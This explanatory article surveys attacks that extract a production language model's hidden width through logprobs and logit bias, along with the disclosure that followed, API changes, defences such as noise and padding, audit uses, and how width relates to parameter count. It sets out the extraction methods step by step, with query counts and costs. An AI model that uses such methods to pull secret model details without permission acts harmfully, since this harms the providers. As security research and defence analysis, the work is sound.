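Carlini and colleagues say that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were also vulnerable, but they published no measurement of either. The only exact widths made public from this episode are therefore those of ada, babbage and babbage-002, which the paper describes as deprecated.

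### Permission, warning and deletion

The team reported the method as a security flaw. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They then gave the companies the standard 90 days before publishing. Google and then OpenAI changed their APIs to limit the combined use of logprobs and logit bias.

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments and then helped check the results. Afterwards, the researchers deleted all the data associated with the attack. They published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because they judged that disclosure could do no harm once OpenAI had deprecated the models, but withheld those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in service.

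### An independent estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues did publish a number for gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured version 0125, which was neither of the versions in the other study. The API didn't always return the same logprobs for the same query, and they suspected that OpenAI was running several copies of the model on different hardware, with slightly different results. If so, a tester who assembles one output from many queries could combine scores from different copies without noticing.

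They solved this by leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. A bias on other tokens changes the constant *C* but not the difference between these two logprobs, so the difference works as a label for the copy that answered. If one copy gives the top two tokens logits of 3 and 2 and another gives them 3.01 and 2, the difference is 1 in every answer from the first and 1.01 in every answer from the second. The tester sorts the answers by this difference and keeps querying until one copy's set of scores is complete.

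The label takes up a second place in the top five, so each query leaves only three tokens to read. The answers are also spread over several copies. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that with four copies and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, collecting a complete output takes about 133,000 queries on average, compared with 25,000 from an API that always gives the same answer.

They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in this way. The singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which they interpret as an upper limit on the width. They estimate the width at about 4,096 because developers traditionally choose powers of two for the hidden dimension, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the limit. Errors in their code or in OpenAI's service could explain the excess, because each corrupted output can add one to the apparent width. An apparent width of 4,600 would require 504 corrupted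 outputs, or about 8 percent of the total.

The figure of 4,096 is a reasonable guess, but it wasn't measured. The power-of-two argument is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. If developers merely prefer round multiples, the width could be 4,608 (nine times 512), which is within the range where the singular values dropped. Finlayson and colleagues' explanation depends on corrupted outputs that they don't identify, and in their tests on open models the drop came exactly at the true width. The confirmed width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 can't be used to check the guess, because it is secret and belongs to a different version.

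The data show that the model's width was at most about 4,650, unless some of its dimensions were almost unused, as in GPT-2 Small. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, an inference that depends on its width and on assumptions about its shape.

The cost estimates from Finlayson and colleagues are less certain than those from Carlini and colleagues. They put the cost of learning such information about gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000. They also give four rough estimates for recovering the entire output space of a similar model, with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens. If the API gives consistent answers, the reference-token method would cost $512 and the faster but unstable method $410. The cost would rise to $2,724 if the API switches between four copies of the model, and to $16,384 if it returns no logprobs. These estimates imply a price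 of about $5 per million queries. At that rate, reading 6,000 tokens on 6,000 prompts from four copies would take 48 million queries and cost about $240, so finding the dimension alone would cost well under $1,000.

### A security flaw or a means of audit

The two teams found the same property of the same API but drew different lessons from it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that model stealing could work on deployed systems, which they and most other researchers had thought impractical. Earlier attacks that recovered exact parameters worked only on small, simpler kinds of networks, and copying a large model's behaviour was rarely cheaper than training one's own. They describe their attack as the first to steal precise information from a deployed transformer. Their paper won a best-paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part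 of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" concludes that API design affects security, since the attack depended on logit bias, a minor convenience for customers. Anthropic had never offered the setting and so was never vulnerable. The paper also argues that publishing the flaw was safer than keeping quiet, because malicious users would probably have discovered it anyway. Finlayson and colleagues found it at the same time, which supports that argument.

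Finlayson and colleagues would prefer that providers keep this access, which they call a feature because it lets outsiders check which model a company is serving. The check relies on the subspace that a model's outputs occupy. This subspace depends on the exact values in the model's final layer, so two models of equal width will almost never share one. In a test on Pythia-70M, an output from one training checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it, or of any similar model.

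Customers could use the subspace that a model's output scores occupy to notice changes that a provider doesn't announce. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden system prompt or retrained only part of the model. A completely new subspace suggests that the provider retrained the whole model. A small change to the subspace would suggest LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and makes a small, structured adjustment to the weights, although the researchers had no efficient test for this case. Comparing subspaces could also expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model against the terms of its licence. The company could escape detection by retraining the model slightly, so a mismatch would not rule out a violation.

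Such monitoring would take fewer queries after the first measurement. A tester who already has the subspace needs only about *h* scores to reconstruct all 100,000 for a new prompt. For a width of 4,096, that means roughly 800 queries under the most efficient scheme, instead of 20,000. The first tester could also publish the subspace so that others wouldn't have to measure it again.

Both teams think the immediate danger is small. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer, and leave open whether attacks like theirs pose more of a threat than training a new model on a rival's answers. Finlayson and colleagues accept that cheap access to full outputs makes it easier to copy a model this way and to reconstruct hidden prompts, but regard these as existing threats. They argue that a competitor can't improve its own model by learning another's width.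 The two teams disagree mainly about what a provider should do. Carlini and colleagues propose a range of defences, while Finlayson and colleagues see no need to change standard practice and warn that removing logit bias would take away a useful tool.

The case for keeping width secret seems weak, since neither team describes any serious harm from disclosing it. The accountability argument is plausible but has little evidence from commercial use. The Pythia test compared known checkpoints of an open model, not unannounced changes by a provider.

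A subspace is also limited as proof of origin, because anyone who extracts it from an API can invent new scores that fit. A model's outputs also lie on an ellipsoid, which is much harder to forge because no known method can find it at the scale of a commercial model. In their 2025 paper on signatures, Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipsoid as an identifier on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even after they adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude.

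One proposal is for a provider to share its ellipsoid with a trusted party, such as an auditor, who could then verify that a set of scores came from the model without seeing its other parameters or the prompt. Outsiders wouldn't need to extract anything, but only the chosen party could verify the scores. The method also requires scores for the full vocabulary, so it can't authenticate ordinary text.

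### The search for later measurements

Searches of research papers and the web found no later measurement of a production model's hidden dimension. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work on the problem, lists only the two 2024 studies as having recovered hidden dimensions from production APIs. An unpublished or obscure measurement may still exist.

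In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues later used logprobs to identify the number format in which a model stores its logits. They searched for a value of the unknown constant that would turn all 20 logprobs in an answer into numbers that a given format can represent. The search is quick for BF16, a coarse 16-bit format with only 65,536 possible values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared to use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16. These results do not reveal the models' width. In their post on the work, *precision extraction*, the researchers add that they could not verify the findings independently, and that current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer expose logprobs.

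Ellis and colleagues tried to measure width under tighter restrictions. Their method, NightVision, needs only the logprob of the token the model produces, not a logit bias or a list of top tokens. It sends each of thousands of unusual prompts up to a million times, with sampling set to favour variety, and keeps the tokens that appear for a large shared group of prompts. It then estimates the width from the rank of the resulting table of scores.

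NightVision was tested on 32 open-source models and no commercial ones. It recovered the exact width in 4 cases and came within 10 percent in 12, with an average error of 23 percent. The largest errors, on some dense models, were between 49 and 64 percent, possibly because even the maximum number of samples was too small. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model. At 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost $200,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues obtained the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for $800.

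## API and model changes that block the measurement

Carlini and colleagues paid at most $800 to measure the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model through OpenAI's API. The same queries stopped working in March 2024. Most ways of blocking the measurement either remove a feature that customers find useful or leave a slower way to make it. One method has almost no effect on customers and causes the measurement to give a wrong width rather than fail.

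### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

Until March 2024, a logit bias changed both the output of OpenAI's model and the logprobs the API returned. After the researchers' warning, OpenAI removed the effect on the logprobs but kept the effect on the output. Customers noticed the change themselves and reported it on OpenAI's developer forum. A user in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated it to March 3. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user reported the same behaviour as of March 4 and said the API would now list the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

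In the toy model with logits of 1, 2, 3 and 0, a bias of 5 on the fourth token still makes the model produce that token most of the time. But if the API returns only the top two logprobs and calculates them without the bias, it always returns −0.44 for the third token and −1.44 for the second, so the fourth token's logprob stays hidden.

The longer list of 20 logprobs doesn't make up for this. Each new prompt has its own hidden vector, which adds 4,096 unknowns for a model with a width of 4,096, while the 20 logprobs give only 19 logit differences. Almost any final layer with a width of 20 or more could reproduce those 20 scores exactly, so the scores alone can't distinguish a width of 1,000 from one of 4,000.

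The change also broke legitimate programs. The user who identified its date had been giving chosen tokens a bias of 100 so that the returned list would contain only those tokens. Other customers used the same method to score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to E. They now get no score for any letter outside the top 20.

Carlini and colleagues report that Google also changed its API, but they don't describe how. They say only that both companies' measures prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

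### Recovery without log-probabilities

Because logit bias still affects the output, the output still carries information about the logits. If a bias of 3 is enough to make an unlikely token overtake the model's favourite and a bias of 2.9 is not, the gap between their logits lies between 2.9 and 3. Carlini and colleagues showed that a tester can recover logits from such observations without seeing any logprobs. They compared several methods by how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones, in bits, and by how many queries each logit took:

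| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top logprob only | small bias | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Output token only | simplest search | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Output token only | improved search | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Output token only | best search | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The best search without logprobs takes about 15 times as many queries as the reference-token method. For a width of 4,096, that raises the minimum from 4.2 million queries to 62 million. If the price rose in proportion, the $800 measurement would have cost about $12,000, which a rival company could easily pay.

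A more efficient search couldn't reduce the number of queries much. OpenAI's API accepted biases on at most 300 tokens at a time, so each answer picks out one of about 300 possibilities and carries at most 8.2 bits. Carlini and colleagues calculate from this that 18 bits of precision needs at least 3.0 queries per logit, assuming that the logits are spread evenly over the range that a bias can reach. All five of their measurements of production models used logprobs, because repeating them with other methods would have cost much more.

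Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on such searches being inefficient. They estimated that reading the full output for one prompt, which covers 100,000 tokens, would take 800,000 calls, or eight per token. That looks too low for the method they had in mind, which repeatedly halves the range in which a logit can lie. Narrowing a range of 100 to one millionth takes about 27 halvings, so a full output would need about 2.7 million calls. They also pointed out that the protection weakens once somebody has paid to find the model's output subspace, because later testers could then use it to cut the work per prompt by a factor of 24.

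### Tighter limits on logit bias

A provider could go further than OpenAI and remove logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias. NightVision, the 2026 method of Ellis and colleagues, doesn't need it, but is expensive and usually gives only a rough width. Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings could also leak logits, such as an unrestricted temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

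Ordinary customers would lose the most if logit bias were removed. OpenAI's help page shows how to use it to stop a model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time", and to keep the word "pot" out of recipes for a cook who doesn't own one. For a site about microwave cooking, a bias of 5 made the word "microwave" appear about as often as the writers wanted, while 1 often had no effect and 10 made it appear too often. Researchers use logit bias to keep outputs within a required form and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

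A block-list would preserve some of this. Customers could forbid "time" and "pot", but they couldn't nudge the model towards "microwave". Carlini and colleagues say a block-list would still prevent their attack, but that depends on how the provider implements it. If forbidden tokens disappeared from the returned logprobs, a tester could forbid the most likely tokens, read the next few and work down the vocabulary. To prevent this, the provider would have to compute the logprobs before applying the list, or cap the list's length. A cap of 300 tokens, like the one on logit bias, would stop the tester far short of a typical hidden size.

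Customers can still recover a token's probability when the provider shrinks the range of biases. Suppose an API returns only the top token's logprob and lets customers either lower a token's logit by exactly 1 or leave it alone. They can't push an unlikely token to the top, but they can lower its logit and measure how much the top token's probability rises. In the toy model, lowering the fourth token's logit from 0 to −1 raises the top token's probability from 0.644 to 0.657, and the customer can calculate the fourth token's probability from that increase. The method is imprecise, at 6.1 bits, because a rare token in a large vocabulary has very little effect on the top token's probability. Carlini and colleagues believed this interface was much stricter than any a provider would really offer.

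A provider could instead keep the setting but limit how many times a customer can use it on the same prompt. With five scores per query, a limit of 819 biased queries would give a tester about 4,096 scores for each prompt. That is too few to measure a model with a width of 4,096 or more, but enough for a narrower one. Carlini and colleagues describe the limit as protecting the narrower models, which seems to be a slip. The provider couldn't tailor the limit to its own model, because the limit would then reveal the width. A tester could also spread the queries over many accounts. To stop this, the provider would have to keep a shared record of everybody's prompts, which is a serious privacy risk. The limit might also block customers with a good reason to send one short prompt thousands of times.

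Providers can monitor for suspicious patterns instead of setting fixed limits. Millions of very short requests that differ only in their biases should be easy to spot, at least if they come from one account. However, attackers have often evaded similar detectors for other attacks on machine-learning systems, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that a robust detector would have to be better than any available in 2024. A false alarm could also cut off a customer doing legitimate bulk testing.

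### What the APIs return now

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces, still listed both settings, with up to 20 logprobs per position and biases from −100 to 100. The page also states that support differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models", which outsiders would most like to measure.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models in 2025. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes a GPT-5 series error message to the same effect. OpenAI then relaxed the rule for some models whose reasoning customers can switch off. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, quotes guidance that GPT-5.2 supports logprobs only when the reasoning effort is "none". Even then, support was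 inconsistent. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 returned the top five logprobs, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

The latest flagship models don't allow this workaround. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting or not supporting an effort of "none". If the rule for GPT-5.2 still applies, customers cannot get logprobs from any of them. This inference agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who state that current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer expose logprobs.

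| Models | Logprobs | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | up to 20 | yes, without effect on logprobs |
| OpenAI o1, o3 and o4-mini | no | no |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | no | unconfirmed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | with reasoning off, up to 20 at best | unconfirmed |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | probably no | unconfirmed |
| Google's frontier models | no | changed in 2024, details unpublished |
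| Anthropic's frontier models | no | never offered |

Hidden reasoning would interfere with the measurement even if OpenAI restored both settings. To rebuild a full set of scores, a tester needs about a thousand queries that all give the final layer the same hidden vector. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought that the customer can't see, and its wording can change between requests. When it does, the visible answer follows different text, so the scores come from different hidden vectors and can't be combined.

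The older models are therefore the best remaining targets. In October 2026, the model list in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still gave no shutdown date for the main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Logit bias may not work reliably on these models either. A user in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* complained that the API silently ignored it when a request also set the temperature or a related sampling option. The same list gave shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which Carlini's team measured, and October 23 for version 0125, which Finlayson's team measured, so nobody can now repeat either measurement through OpenAI's API.

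### Noise in the scores

A provider that wants to keep offering logprobs could add small random errors to them. The errors would have to be the same each time a customer repeated a prompt. Otherwise the customer could average them away, since averaging 100 answers cuts the noise to a tenth.

Carlini and colleagues tested consistent noise of this kind by adding it to logits from GPT-2, ada and babbage and recomputing the final layer. They measured how much the result differed from the true layer, or from their own noise-free reconstruction when they didn't have the true layer. They didn't test whether the width could still be recovered. They call the work preliminary and say that more noise makes extraction harder but also makes the outputs less useful.

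Khilar tested both on a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64 and logits of about unit size:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Measured width | Drop after the 64th singular value | Error in the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 times | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 times | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 times | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 times | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 times | 0.036 |

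The estimated width was correct even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered final layer grew in proportion to the noise. Independent noise spreads thinly over every direction in the output space, while the model's own variation is concentrated in 64 of them, so a tester can find the width by seeing where that concentration ends. Recovering the final layer's matrix requires the exact orientation and scaling of those directions, and any noise disturbs both.

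It would be a mistake to conclude that noise can't protect the width of a commercial model. A standard approximation for random matrices puts the largest singular value of the noise at about

$$
\sigma\left(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m}\right)
$$

for *n* prompts, *m* tokens and noise with standard deviation *σ*. If the logits have a typical size of *s* and vary equally in all *h* directions, the singular values of the model's own outputs are about

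$$
s\sqrt{\frac{nm}{h}}
$$

For a model of width 4,096 measured with 6,000 prompts and 6,000 tokens, noise as large as the logits would hide the drop in singular values that marks the width. The model's singular values would be about 94, while those of the noise would reach 155. With a tenth of the noise, the 155 would fall to 15.5 and the drop should be visible again. These figures assume that the model varies equally in all directions. Real models don't, so their weakest directions would be lost in the noise first and the measured width would be too low, as happened with GPT-2 Small from rounding error alone.

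A tester can still measure the width despite moderate noise by collecting more data, because the model's singular values grow faster than the noise as *n* and *m* increase. The noise also makes logprobs less reliable for customers who use them to judge how confident a model is. It doesn't affect the generated text as long as the provider adds it only to the scores it returns and chooses tokens from the clean ones.

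### A different final layer

None of these defences removes the underlying weakness, which is that the model computes a large set of logits linearly from a short vector. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the final layer in two, with a nonlinear step in between. If the intermediate vector is longer than the vocabulary, the outputs are no longer confined to a small subspace. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second half alone would then need more than 100,000 × 100,000, or 10 billion, parameters, compared with 410 million for the whole final layer of a conventional model with a width of 4,096. A shorter intermediate vector would need fewer parameters and would still mislead a tester, who would measure its length instead of the width of the rest of the network.

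A provider could also switch to a design that avoids the bottleneck, such as a model that reads and writes single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the hidden dimension of almost any language model, so the outputs fill the whole available space and the width can't be inferred from their rank. Finlayson and colleagues consider this option, although they see no need for providers to block the measurement. The switch would also fix some problems caused by splitting text into tokens, but it is the most expensive defence on their list because the provider has to train a new model.

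### Padding a model to a false width

A provider can also change the apparent width of a trained model. Carlini and colleagues add extra columns to the projection matrix, perpendicular to the existing ones, and extend each hidden vector with random numbers to match. The extra columns must be weak enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, but strong enough to look like real directions.

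In the toy model, the column 0.01 × (−1, −1, 1, 0) is perpendicular to both original columns. If the random numbers for the three prompts are 1, −2 and 1, the logits become (0.99, 1.99, 3.01, 0), (3.02, 1.02, 3.98, 5) and (−1.01, 2.99, 2.01, −5). No score moves by more than 0.02, but twice the first output minus the second no longer equals the third, and the smallest singular value rises from 0 to 0.02. With more prompts, the sharpest drop would come after the third singular value, and the tester would report a width of 3 instead of 2.

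The researchers padded GPT-2 Small this way, and its width appeared to be 1,024 instead of the true 768. Padding gives the final layer a third more columns, which adds little computation compared with running the rest of the network.

If the provider drew new random numbers for the padding on every request, a tester could detect it by repeating a prompt and seeing its scores change. The provider can prevent this by computing the numbers from the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same numbers. Every test that counts dimensions would then count the false directions along with the real ones.

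Padding and noise would interfere with the ellipsoid signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025 for proving which model produced a set of scores. Random additions of varying size push the outputs off the ellipsoid by an amount that depends on the strength of the additions. A provider that wants outsiders to be able to verify its outputs therefore has a reason to avoid either defence.

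The measured width is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true width only if the provider hasn't used padding. A provider could also make a model look slightly narrower by deleting directions as weak as the 11 that GPT-2 Small barely uses.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrate padding only on GPT-2 Small and don't report that any company uses it. OpenAI confirmed the widths in their five production results, so the possibility of padding doesn't cast doubt on them. A regulator or auditor measuring an unwilling provider's model would have no such confirmation and would need to inspect the parameters to rule out a false width.

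## From hidden dimension to parameter count

OpenAI confirmed that ada has a hidden dimension of 1,024 and babbage has one of 2,048. If both are dense transformers with 24 layers, they have about 0.35 and 1.3 billion parameters, respectively. These estimates combine measured hidden dimensions with an assumed depth and a dense design that is also assumed. Under other assumptions, models with the same hidden dimension can have very different parameter counts.

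### The rule for dense models

Almost all the parameters of a dense transformer are in the weight matrices of its layers, whose sizes depend on the hidden dimension *d*. The attention step uses four matrices. Two of them, the query and key matrices, turn each token's vector into the numbers that set how much weight each earlier token gets. The value matrix produces the information that attention then mixes, and the output matrix converts the mixture back into an update to the hidden vector. In the standard design each has *d* rows and *d* columns, so attention takes 4*d*² parameters. The feed-forward network has one matrix that expands the vector to 4*d* entries and another that shrinks it back to *d*, which adds 8*d*². For a model with *L* layers,

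$$
N \approx L\,(4d^2 + 8d^2) = 12Ld^2
$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this count for model size. The count leaves out biases and normalisation factors, which grow only in proportion to *d*, and the embedding matrix, which stores one vector of length *d* for each vocabulary token. Some models reuse this matrix as the projection matrix, while others have a separate one of equal size. Older models also store a vector for each position in the text.

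The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists the width, depth and parameter count of eight models, which makes it easy to check parameter estimates against it. The embedding counts below are calculated assuming a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 2,048 positions and a single matrix shared by the token embedding and output projection.

| Model | *d* | *L* | 12*Ld*² | Embeddings | Sum | Published size |
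|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 0.302 billion | 0.054 billion | 0.356 billion | 0.35 billion |
| GPT-3 XL | 2,048 | 24 | 1.21 billion | 0.11 billion | 1.32 billion | 1.3 billion |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.44 billion | 0.21 billion | 6.66 billion | 6.7 billion |
| GPT-3 175B | 12,288 | 96 | 173.9 billion | 0.6 billion | 174.6 billion | 175 billion |

Embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones. XGLM, a multilingual family from 2021, uses the same depths and widths as GPT-3 but has a larger vocabulary. According to *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), the XGLM model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 has 564 million parameters, about 59% more than the 355 million in the matching GPT-3 model. At a width of 4,096, the difference is only about 12% (7.5 billion against 6.7 billion). An outsider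 can usually allow for embeddings, since the size of a commercial model's vocabulary is often public.

The sizes of ada and babbage are easier to infer than most, because each of the eight GPT-3 models has a different width. Only GPT-3 Medium has a width of 1,024, and only GPT-3 XL has a width of 2,048. If ada and babbage belong to that series, we can look up their depths instead of guessing them.

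### Guessing the depth

For a model outside a known series, the scores give no information about depth. XGLM includes two models with a width of 2,048, one with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters and the other with 48 layers and 2.9 billion. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with more extreme shapes, including one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 and another with 207 layers and a width of 768. The 12*Ld*² rule gives them 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the narrower model is slightly larger.

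Developers rarely build commercial models in such shapes, and this is what makes a guess possible. Let *r* be the width divided by the number of layers. Then *L* = *d*/*r*, and the rule becomes

$$
N \approx \frac{12d^3}{r}
$$

If the ratio of width to depth, *r*, is fixed, doubling the width multiplies the parameter count by eight. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends that researchers who study scaling keep *r* constant, partly because they can then calculate width and depth from the parameter count. An outsider who knows the exact width can do the reverse and calculate the parameter count, given a value for *r*.

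The published ratios vary. In the GPT-3 series, *r* runs from 43 to 128, and the three largest models all have a ratio of about 128. The two large Llama 3 models have ratios of 102 and 130. GPT-2 XL is deeper for its width. *mGPT* (2022) contrasts that model's 48 layers and width of 1,600 with the 24 layers and width of 2,048 of a GPT-3 model of comparable size, which gives ratios of 33 and 85. If *r* lies between 43 and 130, a dense model with a width of 4,096 has between 6.3 and 19 billion parameters, a threefold range that results from not knowing the depth.

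Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theoretical reason for the regularity. They model a network's prediction error, or loss, as a sum that includes one term inversely proportional to width and another inversely proportional to depth:

$$
\text{loss} = \frac{c_d}{d} + \frac{c_L}{L} + \dots
$$

For a fixed budget of 12*Ld*² parameters, the loss is lowest when *d*/*L* = *c*<sub>d</sub>/(2*c*<sub>L</sub>), a ratio that doesn't change with model size. The best ratio is about 64, according to an estimate based on results for Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models.

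This supports the guess less than it appears to, because in the same calculation any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5 percent of the part that a better model could remove. For a width of 4,096, that range runs from 23 layers and 4.6 billion parameters to 205 layers and 41 billion. Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same by experiment, with a 6-layer model that came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2 XL's shape. A developer with a reason to build an unusually deep or shallow model would lose little by doing so, so the narrower range rests mostly on convention.

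The convention is also specific to text, so its ratios shouldn't be used for a model trained mainly on something else. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that models of images and mathematics did best at a ratio of about 5, at least ten times smaller than for language.

### Newer layers and the constant 12

Most recent models depart from the standard layer in two ways, which happen to pull the constant in opposite directions.

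Attention works in parallel units called heads. In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the key and value matrices smaller. With *q* query heads and *k* key-value heads, attention has 2*d*²(1 + *k*/*q*) parameters per layer instead of 4*d*², if the combined width of the query heads equals the hidden size *d*.

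A gated feed-forward layer has three matrices instead of two. The extra matrix produces multipliers that scale each entry of the expanded vector. If *f* is the length of the expanded vector, the layer has 3*df* parameters. Setting *f* to 8*d*/3 keeps the count at 8*d*², but many developers choose a larger *f*.

*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, lists the dimensions needed to compute the constants for two Llama 3 models. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so attention has 2.25*d*² parameters per layer. Its expanded vector is 3.5 times as long as its hidden vector, so the feed-forward part has 10.5*d*², for a total of 12.75*d*² per layer. Llama 3 405B has 2.125*d*² in attention and 9.75*d*² in the feed-forward part, for a total of 11.875*d*² per layer.

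| | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| *L* | 80 | 126 |
| Constant | 12.75 | 11.875 |
| Layers, with the model's own constant | 68.5 billion | 401.6 billion |
| Layers, with 12 | 64.4 billion | 405.9 billion |

Embeddings account for most of the parameters still missing from the estimates for the 70 and 405 billion parameter models. Using 12 for either model causes an error of less than 10 percent, which is far smaller than a threefold uncertainty about depth. An outsider can therefore keep using 12 for dense models with little loss of accuracy.

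### How experts break the rule

The error is much larger in a mixture-of-experts model. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3's parameters matrix by matrix. The first three of its 61 layers each have an ordinary gated feed-forward network with 396 million parameters. Each of the other 58 has 257 experts. Each expert is a small gated network that maps the hidden vector to only 2,048 entries and has 44 million parameters. The experts in one layer therefore total 11.3 billion parameters, compared with 187 million for the layer's attention.

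Each expert takes a vector of length 7,168 and returns one of the same length, so the developer could double the number of experts without changing the width, the depth or the final layer.

For DeepSeek-V3, 12*Ld*² gives 37.6 billion parameters, which is about an eighteenth of the true total of 671 billion but very close to the 37 billion active for each token. It matches the active count because DeepSeek sized the active part of each layer like an ordinary layer, then added experts that the token doesn't use. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token uses nine experts of 44 million parameters each. Together they have 396 million parameters, exactly the size of the feed-forward network in each of the model's three dense layers.

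The table shows how well this applies to other published models. It groups them by width and uses each model's true depth in the last column.

| Model | *d* | *L* | Total parameters | Active parameters | 12*Ld*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B (dense) | 4,096 | 32 | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 6.4 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 8.7 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4,096 | 60 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 12.1 billion |
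| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,096 | 94 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 18.9 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 5,120 | 60 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 18.9 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 40 | 748 billion | 16 billion | 12.6 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 37.6 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 37.6 billion |
| LLaMA 65B (dense) | 8,192 | 80 | 65 billion | 65 billion | 64.4 billion |
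| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 8,192 | 80 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 64.4 billion |

The figures for Alibaba's Qwen models come from Qwen's model card for the 397-billion-parameter model and from NVIDIA's *qwen3 235b a22b*. Most of the other figures come from DeepSeek's reports, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The shape of DeepSeek-V2 comes from a specification in *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026).

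Among models with a hidden size of 4,096, the largest parameter count is 59 times the smallest. Knowing the number of layers as well wouldn't be enough to determine the count. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have the same hidden size and number of layers, yet V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters, because it has 384 routed experts per layer instead of 256 and each expert is 1.5 times as wide.

Active parameters follow 12*Ld² much more closely than total parameters do, staying within a factor of 1.5 of it in all ten rows. But the mixture-of-experts rows come from only two developers, and others could size the active part of a layer differently. An outsider also has to guess the depth. Using the width-to-depth ratio of 128 from the larger GPT-3 models would give 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters for every model with a width of 4,096. The three mixture-of-experts models at that width have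 two to three and a half times as many active parameters, partly because they are deeper.

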